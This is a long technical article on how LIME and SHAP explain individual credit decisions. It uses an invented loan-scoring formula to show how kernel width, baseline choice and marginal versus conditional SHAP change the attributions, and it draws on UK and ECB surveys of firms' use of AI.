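# Are LIME and SHAP Adequate for Tracing the Decisions of Complex Models?

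## What does it take to trace a decision made by a complex model?

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single output of a trained machine-learning model, such as a loan applicant's risk score. Both give each input a number that represents its effect on that output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gets its numbers by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Lenders, insurers and other firms offer these numbers as evidence of how they reached a decision.

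Suppose a bank refuses someone a personal loan. The applicant filled in a form, the bank bought a credit report, and a model used both to produce a risk score, which was above the bank's limit. The applicant complains, and an employee has to trace the decision. Tracing it can mean three different things, each of which requires different evidence.

The employee may have to find out which figures went into the model and where they came from, which version of the model was running that day, what the limit was, and whether anyone looked at the case before the letter went out. The bank can answer these questions only if it kept records at the time.

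Tracing can also mean finding out which inputs affected the model's output. Even with every figure and the exact model, the employee may not know whether the score was high because of the applicant's debt, a missed payment or a short credit history. Finding out requires analyzing the model.

Or the applicant may want to know whether the refusal was correct and lawful. That depends largely on facts outside the model: whether the missed payment belonged to this applicant, whether people in a similar position tend to default, and whether the law lets a lender use the data this way.

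LIME and SHAP address only which inputs moved the output, and they take the data and the model as given. If a credit agency has mixed up two people's files, the bank's data may contain a missed payment that belongs to someone else. SHAP can then assign part of the score to that missed payment. This describes the model accurately, because the model did use the missed payment, but SHAP would assign the same amount if the record were correct.

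### Traceability beyond the model

In engineering standards, traceability covers much more than a model's calculation. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on accountability in software engineering, collects several definitions. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between two or more things, especially where one precedes the other, as a requirement precedes the test that checks it. A technical report on configuration management defines it as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". A design principle from the US standards agency NIST requires that security-relevant actions be traceable to the people or organisations on whose behalf they were taken. Joshua Kroll's paper *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also presents traceability as a principle for putting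 accountability into practice in computing systems.

In this wider sense, tracing the refused loan means following a chain. The credit report provides the figures that go into the model, the figures and the model version determine the score, and the score and the limit determine the refusal. The trace also includes who at the bank set the limit, when and why, as well as which past loans developers used to train the model and for what purpose, possibly a different one. LIME and SHAP cover only the link between the figures and the score.

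Even a complete chain would not answer the applicant's last question, because a bank can keep a perfect record of an unlawful refusal. *From Traceability to Justifiability* notes that the standards' definitions reach towards justification. However, nothing in the traced record establishes whether a system meets those definitions.

A decision record consists of the stored inputs, model version and output for one decision, along with what people did with that output. Explanations also depend on this record. To run SHAP in June on a refusal from March, a bank needs the March inputs and the March model. If it has since retrained the model and kept no copy of the March version, SHAP will explain a different model, and the bank won't be able to tell from the SHAP values.

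Some faults can only be found by comparing many cases. A bank's model might refuse applicants from one district far more often than their repayment history warrants, even though each file looks reasonable on its own. The bank can make these comparisons through ongoing monitoring, which means repeatedly measuring a system's inputs, outputs, errors and effects on people while it is in use.

### Why complex models need a separate explanation

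A feature is one input to a model, such as the applicant's debt or length of credit history. In a traditional scorecard, each feature adds a fixed number of points, so anyone can see which features counted and by how much. A model is complex if nobody can follow its calculation from inputs to output in this way, even with the full code.

Gradient boosting is the most common example in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported uses of AI. Transformers, the design behind large language models, came second with 10%. A gradient boosting model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether debt exceeds a certain amount or whether the oldest account is less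 than two years old. Training adds the trees one at a time, each chosen to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. A lender can print out every tree, but debt may appear in most of them, alongside different features each time, so nobody can work out its effect on one applicant by reading them.

Sometimes the bank cannot print the trees, because another company built the model. Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses in the 2024 survey. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technology they had and 34% a complete one, and the Bank of England attributed this largely to third-party models. The share of AI supplied by third parties has since grown. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the October 2026 edition of the survey, puts it at 39% of all systems and 53% of those that firms rate as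 highly material.

LIME and the general form of SHAP only require sending inputs to a model and collecting its outputs, so a bank can run them on a supplier's model if the supplier allows enough queries. The bank would still not learn what data the supplier trained the model on, or whether the supplier changed the model last month.

LIME and SHAP produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate procedure generates after training. These explanations can be wrong about how the model calculated its output because they are not part of that calculation. By contrast, a scorecard's points are added up to calculate its score.

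Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as one applicant's score, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many cases. The two can differ. For example, debt may be the most influential feature across all of a bank's customers but play no part in the refusal of someone who owes nothing. The employee needs a local explanation to answer a complaint about one loan. A risk manager deciding whether the bank should use the model at all will want a global one, and can get a rough version by averaging the sizes of SHAP's local numbers over many applicants.

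### How widely firms use these methods

SHAP is common in UK finance. In the 2024 survey, 81% of the firms that used AI had a method for explaining it, and more than half of firms used three or more. The two most popular methods, which did not include LIME, were feature importance (a global ranking of the inputs) at 72% and SHAP at 64%. Even if those percentages count only firms with an explanation method, about half of all AI-using firms used SHAP.

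These figures are self-reported by 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. They measure only whether a firm uses a method, so a firm that once tried SHAP on a single fraud model may well count the same as one that runs it on every refused loan. The survey is therefore better evidence that firms know the tools than that they rely on them to trace decisions.

The 2026 edition drew on 196 firms. Of these, 86% used AI, up from 75% two years earlier, though the regulators caution that differences in respondents and scope limit the comparison. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, according to DIGIT, and about as many reported periodic reviews of their systems. That is low for something so basic, and it may partly reflect what firms count as monitoring. When the regulators asked in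 2024 how firms monitored whether their models worked, 88% of AI-using firms reported accuracy and related measures.

Banks in the euro area describe a similar mix of tools. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the larger ones, held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks combine expert review during development with regular monitoring of performance, and use explanation tools to check that results are plausible. When these tools are part of monitoring, a bank can use an attribution, the number that a method assigns to one feature, to alert its own analysts to possible problems as well as to give a customer a reason.

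Most of the 13 banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some could name the risk factors behind an output but could not describe the decision process in detail. The ECB found that the banks had no shared understanding of what explainability means in practice, so one bank may mean something much weaker than another when it calls a system "fully explainable". The ECB presents all this as the banks' own account, without a supervisory assessment.

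Banks in the workshops also differed in what they meant by human involvement. People generally make the credit decision with a model's support, except on small retail loans, where the process is sometimes automatic. At some banks, an employee's only role is to explain the decision to a customer who asks. That employee had no part in the decision and can only reconstruct it afterwards from what the bank stored and what an explanation tool produces.

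### A loan refusal in numbers

A small invented model makes it possible to check an explanation against the truth. Real credit models are far larger, and nobody can read the right answer off them, but here the whole formula is in view:

risk score = 10 + 20D + 10H + 30DM

D stands for high debt, H for a short credit history and M for a missed payment. Each is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if not. The bank refuses anyone who scores 50 or more.

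Every applicant starts with 10 points. High debt adds 20 and a short history adds 10. The last term multiplies D by M, so a missed payment adds 30 points only when the applicant also has high debt. Statisticians call this kind of joint effect an interaction, and models built from decision trees can contain many of them.

The applicant has all three marks against them and scores 70. Changing one feature at a time gives these results:

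| Change | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 | 70 | Refuse |
| No high debt (D = 0) | 10 + 0 + 10 + 0 | 20 | Approve |
| No missed payment (M = 0) | 10 + 20 + 10 + 0 | 40 | Approve |
| No short history (H = 0) | 10 + 20 + 0 + 30 | 60 | Refuse |

Two of the three changes would reverse the refusal. The third, a longer credit history, would lower the score by 10 points, but the applicant would still be refused. Credit history never decides the outcome under this formula, because applicants with both high debt and a missed payment score 60 or 70, and everyone else scores 40 or less. A short history raises every applicant's score, so an explanation of the score should mention it, but it isn't a reason for the refusal.

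The limit of 50 is not part of the formula either. If the bank had set it at 75, the same applicant would have got the loan with the same score of 70, and any explanation of that score would be identical. An employee with the attributions but no decision record could not tell from them whether the bank had granted or refused the loan.

The table also shows why the score is hard to divide among the features. Removing debt lowers it by 50 points, removing the missed payment by 30 and removing the short history by 10, for a total of 90. But the applicant's score is only 60 points above the 10 that everyone starts with. The total is too large because it counts the 30 joint points twice, once for debt and once for the missed payment. If a method must give each feature a single number, and those numbers must add up to 60, it has to split the 30 points between the two, and the formula does not determine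 how.

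## How does LIME explain a single decision?

LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the complex model's outputs, and the surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. The method comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

### The algorithm

1. LIME describes the case as a row of switches, all turned on. For a text, each switch is a word. For the refused loan applicant, the switches are high debt, short history and missed payment.
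2. It makes altered copies of the case by turning off switches at random. A typical number is 5,000.
3. It sends every copy to the complex model and stores the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using only a few of the switches, and reports the coefficients.

In symbols, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that minimises

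L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model and g is any candidate from a chosen class of simple models, usually linear ones. L measures how badly g imitates f near the case:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each altered copy appears in this sum as z, the form that the complex model accepts, and as z′, the form made of switches. The sum multiplies the squared difference between the two models' outputs by the weight π(z), which equals exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. When σ is small, only very similar copies count much, and increasing it gives more weight to distant ones.

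Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any g with more than K features, which makes K a strict limit on the explanation's length. A larger K may reduce the error L, but it gives the reader more to take in. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME first picks features with the Lasso, a type of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a 1,000-tree model.

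For tables of numbers, the standard software first divides each feature into four ranges that hold equal shares of the training data. To make each copy, it picks a range for each feature at random and then a value inside that range. The feature's switch is on if the range contains the applicant's own value. Each coefficient therefore applies to a condition such as "debt is between 8,000 and 15,000". Because the software draws each feature separately, some copies have combinations of values that no real applicant would have.

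Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew the right answer. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME's explanations, also ten words long, recovered over 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features in a simple model, but the researchers did not check the size of the coefficients.

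### The refused loan

The invented loan model has only eight combinations of its three features, so LIME can use all of them and the results don't depend on chance. The table gives the surrogate's coefficients for three ways of weighting the combinations, with no penalty on coefficient size. R² measures how well the surrogate matches the weighted outputs, and a value of 1 is a perfect match.

| Weight of each combination | High debt (D) | Short history (H) | Missed payment (M) | Surrogate's score for the applicant | R² |
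|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 35 | 10 | 15 | 62.5 | 0.87 |
| Halved for each changed feature | 40 | 10 | 20 | 66.7 | 0.91 |
| Almost zero after any change | 50 | 10 | 30 | 70 | Almost 1 |

The applicant's true score is 70. With equal weights, the surrogate's score is 7.5 points too low, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce the extra 30 points that the model adds when debt and a missed payment occur together. If the bank's limit had been 65, the surrogate would have approved an applicant whom the model refused.

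The surrogate with the narrow weighting reproduces the true score, and its coefficients match the effects of removing one feature at a time. It is less accurate further from the case being explained. For someone whose only mark is a short credit history, it gives −10 points, while the model gives 20.

Both sets of coefficients accurately describe the same formula, but the first averages over every mix of features and the last describes single changes to this applicant. Debt counts more than twice as much as the missed payment in one set and less than twice as much in the other. The model doesn't determine which set is right, because the analyst decides what counts as "near".

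Analysts often keep the software's default neighborhood width, which is quite wide. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives a formula for the weights. The average copy differs from the applicant on three quarters of the features, yet under this formula it still gets about 60% of the full weight. An explanation with these settings is therefore less local than LIME's full name, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, suggests.

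Narrowing the kernel can cause a different problem, because the software also applies a ridge penalty, which pulls all coefficients towards zero. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, showed that at narrow widths the sample weights become so small that this penalty dominates the fit. A bank that narrowed the kernel and kept the penalty might get values close to zero for the loan example, instead of 50, 10 and 30. Visani and colleagues argue for dropping the penalty, because it is meant for noisy data and a model's outputs contain no noise.

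### What the coefficients converge to

As the number of copies grows, the coefficients settle at fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for these values in the standard software for tables. For a wide kernel, it reduces to a difference between two averages:

coefficient = average output inside the applicant's range − average output outside it

The same rule applies to the loan example. The four combinations with high debt have an average score of 50 and the four without it have an average of 15, so the coefficient is the difference, 35.

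The theory has some reassuring consequences. If the complex model is in fact linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient for that feature, and a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

However, the factor of proportion depends on the ranges, and it can be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg took a linear model with ten features, data spread evenly between −10 and 10, and a case near the middle. Changing the number of ranges from four to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero. An analyst who saw only the five-range result would conclude that none of the features mattered. The coefficients shrink because the case now falls in the central range, where the average value is about the same as the average outside it, leaving almost no difference between the two.

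The kernel width can have a similar effect. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg studied a simplified version of LIME on a model that computes 10 times one feature minus 10 times another. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model gives both features equal weight. At a width of 0.53, the second feature vanished from the explanation. They later found that the width cannot distort the explanation of a linear model this way in the standard software. For a nonlinear model of wine data, however, changing the width reversed the sign of a coefficient.

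The theory also implies that two applicants who fall into the same range on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The complex model may still score them differently, so one could be refused and the other approved. The bank could not use LIME to explain the difference.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) examined what someone can learn about a model's other outputs from a local explanation. One of their proofs concerns the gradient, the model's slope at the case being explained. If the model can be any smooth function, however complex, knowing the gradient does not narrow down how it would classify a random sample of other cases. The gradient becomes informative once we know limits on how steep and how curved the model is. Günther and colleagues count LIME as a variant of gradient methods. This description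 fits LIME better when it uses a narrow kernel and does not group feature values into ranges than when it runs as the standard software, which averages over much of the data.

### Why two runs can differ

A model with 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million possible combinations, so LIME draws a random sample of them. A second run on the same applicant draws a different sample and fits different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the copies by their closeness to the original. Later measurements show that its robustness depends heavily on the settings.

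*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures of how consistent LIME's explanations are across repeated runs, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index compares every pair of runs and averages the share of features that both selected. The Coefficients Stability Index looks at one feature at a time, calculating a 95% confidence interval for its coefficient in each run and counting how often two runs' intervals overlap. Very uncertain coefficients have wide intervals, which overlap easily, so a high score on this second index can mean precise agreement or just a lot of uncertainty.

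They tried the indices on 56,311 loans pooled from several Italian financial institutions, about 3% of which went to bad payers. After reducing the data to 20 features, they trained a gradient boosting model and ran LIME ten times on a customer the model had correctly classified as a good payer. Each explanation listed seven features. With suitable settings, the runs agreed, and the main reasons, a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments in the past year, made financial sense. With a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, the explanations for the same customer changed completely from one run to the next.

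This shows that settings alone can make LIME unreliable on credit data, but one customer is too few to show how often it happens. *Explanations of Machine Learning predictions* (2020), a paper on predicting loan defaults, found only small changes in the size of the coefficients between runs. Visani and colleagues also tried a version of their model with 100 features. LIME gave almost all of them similar, low values, which made the explanation useless regardless of its stability.

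Results for images have been worse. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained a network's outputs for 100 photographs, using ten random seeds for each. A seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws. They compared the 20 most important image regions between runs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of regions in both lists by the number in either list. With the default settings and over 2,000 copies, the index was about 0.4, so two lists of 20 shared only about 11 regions.

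The cause is the weighting that Ribeiro and colleagues expected to help. The default kernel for images is so narrow that, in a picture with 20 regions, removing one region cuts a copy's weight to about one ten-millionth, and LIME almost never draws a copy with so few regions removed. Nearly all copies therefore have almost no effect on the fit, so the ridge penalty dominates and the ranking depends on chance. The default kernel for tables is much wider, so the figure of 0.4 should not be applied to loan decisions.

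### When the applicant changes slightly

Variation between runs on one applicant comes only from random sampling. The explanation can also change when the applicant's data change slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measured this in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* by searching near a case for the input whose explanation differed most from that of the case. They divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so a high ratio means that a tiny difference in the data can produce a very different explanation.

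"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" applied LIME and SHAP to random forests, which average many decision trees, on several standard data sets. In the Boston housing data, nearly identical cases received considerably different explanations. Both methods were stable on a simple linear classifier but varied a lot on a small neural network. Adding slight noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the predicted probabilities, but it changed LIME's explanations more than those of most other methods.

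Some of that variation may be sampling noise, since Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not mention fixing LIME's random seed. Some may also come from the ranges, as Garreau and von Luxburg suggest. If one range ends at a debt of 10,000, applicants owing 9,990 and 10,010 fall in different ranges and can get quite different explanations, even if the model gives them similar predictions.

A change in the explanation can also be correct. In the loan model, high debt adds 50 points for someone with a missed payment and 20 for someone without one, so their explanations should differ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They think an explanation meant to trace an output exactly back to its inputs should include even erratic influences. A bank can separate the sources of variation by running LIME many times on each of two similar applicants.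 If the averages differ by more than the repeated runs for each applicant do, sampling is not the reason, and the bank can check whether the applicants fall on opposite sides of a range boundary.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to fix the seed, so that every run draws the same copies and gives the same result. A bank can then reproduce an explanation later if the decision record also includes the kernel width, the ranges and the software version. But a different seed might have produced a different explanation, and fixing the seed hides that variation.

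Drawing more copies reduces the noise, but halving it takes roughly four times as many. Tan and colleagues reduced it faster by drawing mostly close copies, instead of drawing from everywhere and discounting the distant ones. On their photographs, this gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies. The method converges to the same coefficients as ordinary LIME, so its explanations still depend on the kernel width. In the loan example, which has no sampling noise, the coefficient for debt still ranges from 35 to 50 as the kernel width changes.

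Deterministic variants remove the random draws. DLIME, for example, selects real cases from the training data by grouping similar ones together. Visani and colleagues point out that DLIME may imitate the model badly where training cases are scarce. An applicant with an unusual history could then get the same wrong explanation every time.

Visani and colleagues found that a wider kernel makes explanations more stable but a worse match for the model. In their method, OptiLIME, the analyst sets a minimum R² and the software searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. The search took about two minutes per person on a medical data set. The minimum R² replaces an obscure setting with one that an analyst can defend, but its value still affects the explanation. In the loan example, a minimum of 0.90 gives debt a coefficient of about 38, and 0.95 gives about 44.

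Some variants avoid ranges. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the explanations from one of these, C-LIME, can change as the input changes. The limit is looser for steeper models and for copies drawn closer to the case, so the guarantee is weakest where a local explanation would need to be most precise.

LIME now has so many variants that record-keeping has become a problem. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites variants that include versions for graphs, survival models and time series, as well as a different method also called C-LIME. If a file records only that a decision was "explained with LIME", nobody can repeat the calculation from it.

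## How does SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs?

SHAP's attributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. LIME doesn't guarantee this. With equal weights, its surrogate gave the refused applicant 62.5 points instead of 70. SHAP's total is exact because it uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort.

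### The Shapley value

When several players earn something together, the amount each one adds can depend on who has already joined. Under Shapley's rule, each player's share is the average amount the total rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

In the loan model, the players are high debt (D), short history (H) and missed payment (M). An applicant with none of them scores 10 and the refused applicant scores 70, so SHAP divides 60 points among the three players.

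| Order of joining | D adds | H adds | M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, H, M | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| D, M, H | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| H, D, M | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| H, M, D | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| M, D, H | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| M, H, D | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 10 | 15 |

The 30 joint points go to debt or the missed payment, whichever joins later. Each joins later in half of the orders, so each gets 15 of them on average.

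The general formula groups together the orders that give the same result:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the score with only the features in S present, so the last bracket is what i adds to that group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) write out the formula for three players in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, where the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. With these weights, the Shapley value of debt is 1/3 × 50 + 1/6 × 20 + 1/6 × 50 + 1/3 × 20 = 35.

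Only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

The axioms lead to an even split of joint effects, which many people seem to find natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people on an online task marketplace a small model of disease risk. A patient with both a cough and a fever had a risk of 80, against an average of 20, and the participants divided the 60 points between the two symptoms as they thought best. The most common answer was 30 each. But this was an easy case, because the two symptoms played the same role in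 the model.

### From games to models

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating a model's features as the players and its output as the payout:

output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The reference score is φ₀, and each other term is one feature's attribution. LIME's explanations are also sums of this kind. According to Lundberg and Lee, Shapley values are the only attributions of this form that have all three of these properties: local accuracy, missingness, and consistency. Local accuracy means the terms add up to the model's output. Missingness means an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group of other features as before, its attribution does not fall.

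These three properties are not quite enough to single out Shapley values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample in which a model multiplies three yes-or-no features and a rule always introduces them in the same order. The rule gives the last feature all the credit, yet it has all three properties. The symmetry axiom, which Lundberg and Lee considered redundant, is needed to exclude this rule.

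A bigger difficulty is that a player can stay out of a game, but a credit model needs a value for every input. It cannot compute a score with the debt field left blank. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the output one would expect knowing only the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(x) | the applicant's values for S ]

To calculate this, the analyst has to fill in the absent features with values from elsewhere. The axioms do not determine which values to use, because they apply to v only after the analyst has chosen it. For this reason, Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness result does not single out one explanation of a model.

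### Choosing a baseline

The simplest option is to take the missing values from one reference case, the baseline. The table of joining orders used an applicant with no marks against them. An analyst could also compare the refused applicant with someone who has high debt but a long history and no missed payment:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | D | H | M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
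| No marks | 10 | 35 | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| High debt only | 30 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The model and the refused applicant are the same in both rows, but the main reason changes from high debt to the missed payment. Debt gets zero in the lower row because the refused applicant and the baseline applicant both have it, so it cannot explain the difference between their scores. The bank could not choose between the two baseline applicants by requiring one it would approve, because it would approve both. The lower row also ranks the short history above debt, although removing the debt would reverse the refusal and a longer history would not.

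Sundararajan and Najmi see this flexibility as useful. Someone denied a loan may want to know what they could change, so the baseline can share their age and other fixed characteristics, which then get attributions of zero. But readers have to know the baseline to understand the numbers, because age will get zero in this case even if the model uses it heavily.

Both rows add up exactly, so an exact total is no evidence that the baseline was sensible. Yet some writers offer the total as a reason to trust an explanation. *SHARC* (Vadrevu, 2026) applies SHAP to a model of how much capital a bank needs under stress, and presents the absence of any unexplained remainder as support for auditing. An auditor would still have to ask which baseline the bank used.

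In practice, analysts usually take a data set as the baseline, often a sample of the training data, and average over its rows. For a linear model with independent features, the result is simple:

attribution = coefficient × (applicant's value − average value)

If a model adds 2 points for every 1,000 of debt and the average debt is 10,000, SHAP attributes 10 points to debt for someone who owes 15,000. It attributes zero to debt for someone who owes exactly 10,000, even if debt is the model's most important feature. SHAP therefore explains how an applicant differs from the average customer. Aas and colleagues contrast this with LIME, which compares the applicant with an average over similar people.

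### Marginal and conditional versions

When the baseline is a data set, the analyst also has to decide which rows can supply the missing values. Marginal SHAP uses all of them, while conditional SHAP uses only rows that match the applicant on the features already present. Both give the same attributions if the features are independent, but features in lending data rarely are.

Suppose half of a bank's customers have both high debt and a missed payment, and the other half have neither. Half of each group also has a short history. The average score is then 40, so SHAP divides the remaining 30 points among the refused applicant's inputs.

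| Version | D | H | M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 17.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Conditional | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 30 |

The marginal calculation includes scores for people with high debt and no missed payment, although the bank has no such customers. The conditional calculation avoids these combinations. But because everyone with high debt at this bank also has a missed payment, the two features carry the same information and get equal attributions.

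Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They consider a model that outputs its first feature and ignores its second. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always match. When the output is 1, it is 0.5 above average. The conditional version credits 0.25 of this to each feature, while the marginal version credits all of it to the first.

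Janzing and colleagues distinguish facts about a person from the numbers that go into an algorithm. A person's debt and missed payments may have a common cause, but someone using the algorithm can change the number for debt and leave the other numbers alone. They argue that an explanation of the algorithm should measure the effect of that kind of change, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP conditionally and used the marginal calculation only as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think the marginal calculation is the correct definition.

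Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. Such attributions could lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that a model used someone's sex. The conditional version also fails when data are sparse. If no other row shares any of the applicant's exact values, every feature gets the same attribution. This can easily happen with continuous features such as income. Counting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

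Aas and colleagues defend the conditional version. They want v(S) to be the best estimate of the output for someone who knows only the values of the features in S, and that person would use the correlations between features. Ignoring these correlations can give very wrong explanations by this standard, even for a linear model.

For tracing a decision, the marginal version seems the better choice, because a feature that the model ignores cannot have affected the score. But it relies on the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that may never occur in practice and on which nobody has tested the model. The conditional version is better for finding out what each fact about an applicant suggests about their score, including indirectly through other features.

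### The cost of an exact answer

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every group of features, and n features form 2ⁿ groups. Ten features form 1,024 groups, and 30 form over a billion. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten features. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a method that is both exact and fast for every model is very unlikely to exist.

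SHAP values can be much easier to compute for some kinds of model. A linear model with independent features needs only one multiplication per feature. For a function that returns the largest of its n inputs, Lundberg and Lee describe an exact method whose running time grows with n².

For models without such a shortcut, they proposed Kernel SHAP, which uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME. They proved that the regression gives Shapley values if it has no penalty on complexity and if each group of s features has this weight:

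weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

C(n, s) is the number of groups of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the applicant. In the loan example, the other six groups all have the same weight. Kernel SHAP therefore gives the same coefficients (35, 10 and 15) as LIME with equal weights, but its constant is 10 instead of 2.5, so the constant and coefficients add up to the true score of 70.

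The coefficients match only because the model's one interaction involves two features. If three features had a joint effect, LIME with equal weights would give each a quarter of it, while SHAP would give each a third. LIME's weights fall with distance from the applicant, but Kernel SHAP's are highest for the smallest and largest groups. With ten features, a group of one gets the same weight as a group of nine and 70 times the weight of a group of five.

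When there are too many groups, the software draws a random sample of them, favouring those with large weights. For each group, it averages the model's output over the baseline rows, known as the background. With 1,024 groups and 100 background rows, explaining one applicant can take about 100,000 model outputs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026) needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases with these settings, or roughly ten seconds each.

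### Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP, an algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, quickly calculates exact SHAP values for models built from decision trees, including the gradient boosting models that lenders often use. To find v(S), it follows the tests down each tree. If a test uses a feature in S, the algorithm takes the applicant's branch. Otherwise, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

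Consider a tree that first tests for high debt and then, only for people who have it, for a missed payment. It gives 10 points without high debt, 30 with high debt alone and 60 with both. Of 100 training cases, 40 had high debt, and 10 of those 40 had also missed a payment. If only the applicant's missed payment is present, the algorithm takes both branches at the debt test:

v(missed payment) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30

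v is calculated the same way for the other groups. It is 21 with neither feature present and 37.5 with debt alone. An applicant with both debt and a missed payment scores 60, of which Tree SHAP attributes 23.25 points to debt and 15.75 to the missed payment.

These values are exact only under a certain assumption about the data. If people who miss payments are more likely to have high debt, a true conditional calculation would give the debt branch a weight above the algorithm's 0.4. But when debt is known and the missed payment is not, the algorithm uses the correct share, 10 out of 40. Which correlations it accounts for depends on the order of the tests in the tree. Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that the method assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". Aas and colleagues, who judge methods against the conditional version, report that Tree SHAP can be highly inaccurate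 when features are correlated.

The software described in *Explainable AI for Trees* also has an option that treats the features as independent, which corresponds to the marginal version. Two analysts can therefore run Tree SHAP on the same model and applicant and get different numbers, even though both calculations are exact.

The direct calculation takes time proportional to T × L × 2ⁿ, for n features and T trees with up to L leaves each. Tree SHAP replaces 2ⁿ with the square of the trees' depth. It tracks what share of all groups of features reaches each leaf, instead of handling the groups one by one. The linearity axiom lets it add up the results from separate trees. With 100 features and a depth of 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained an output of a model of this size, with 1,000 trees, in 0.08 seconds.

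They also introduced SHAP interaction values, which report joint effects separately. For the refused applicant, compared with someone with no marks, these values are 20 points for debt alone, 10 for the short history, 0 for the missed payment alone and 30 for debt and the missed payment together. They match the loan formula exactly and show that the missed payment counts only in combination with debt, which a reader could not tell from its single attribution of 15. However, the explanation can become long, because 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

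### How much the results vary between runs

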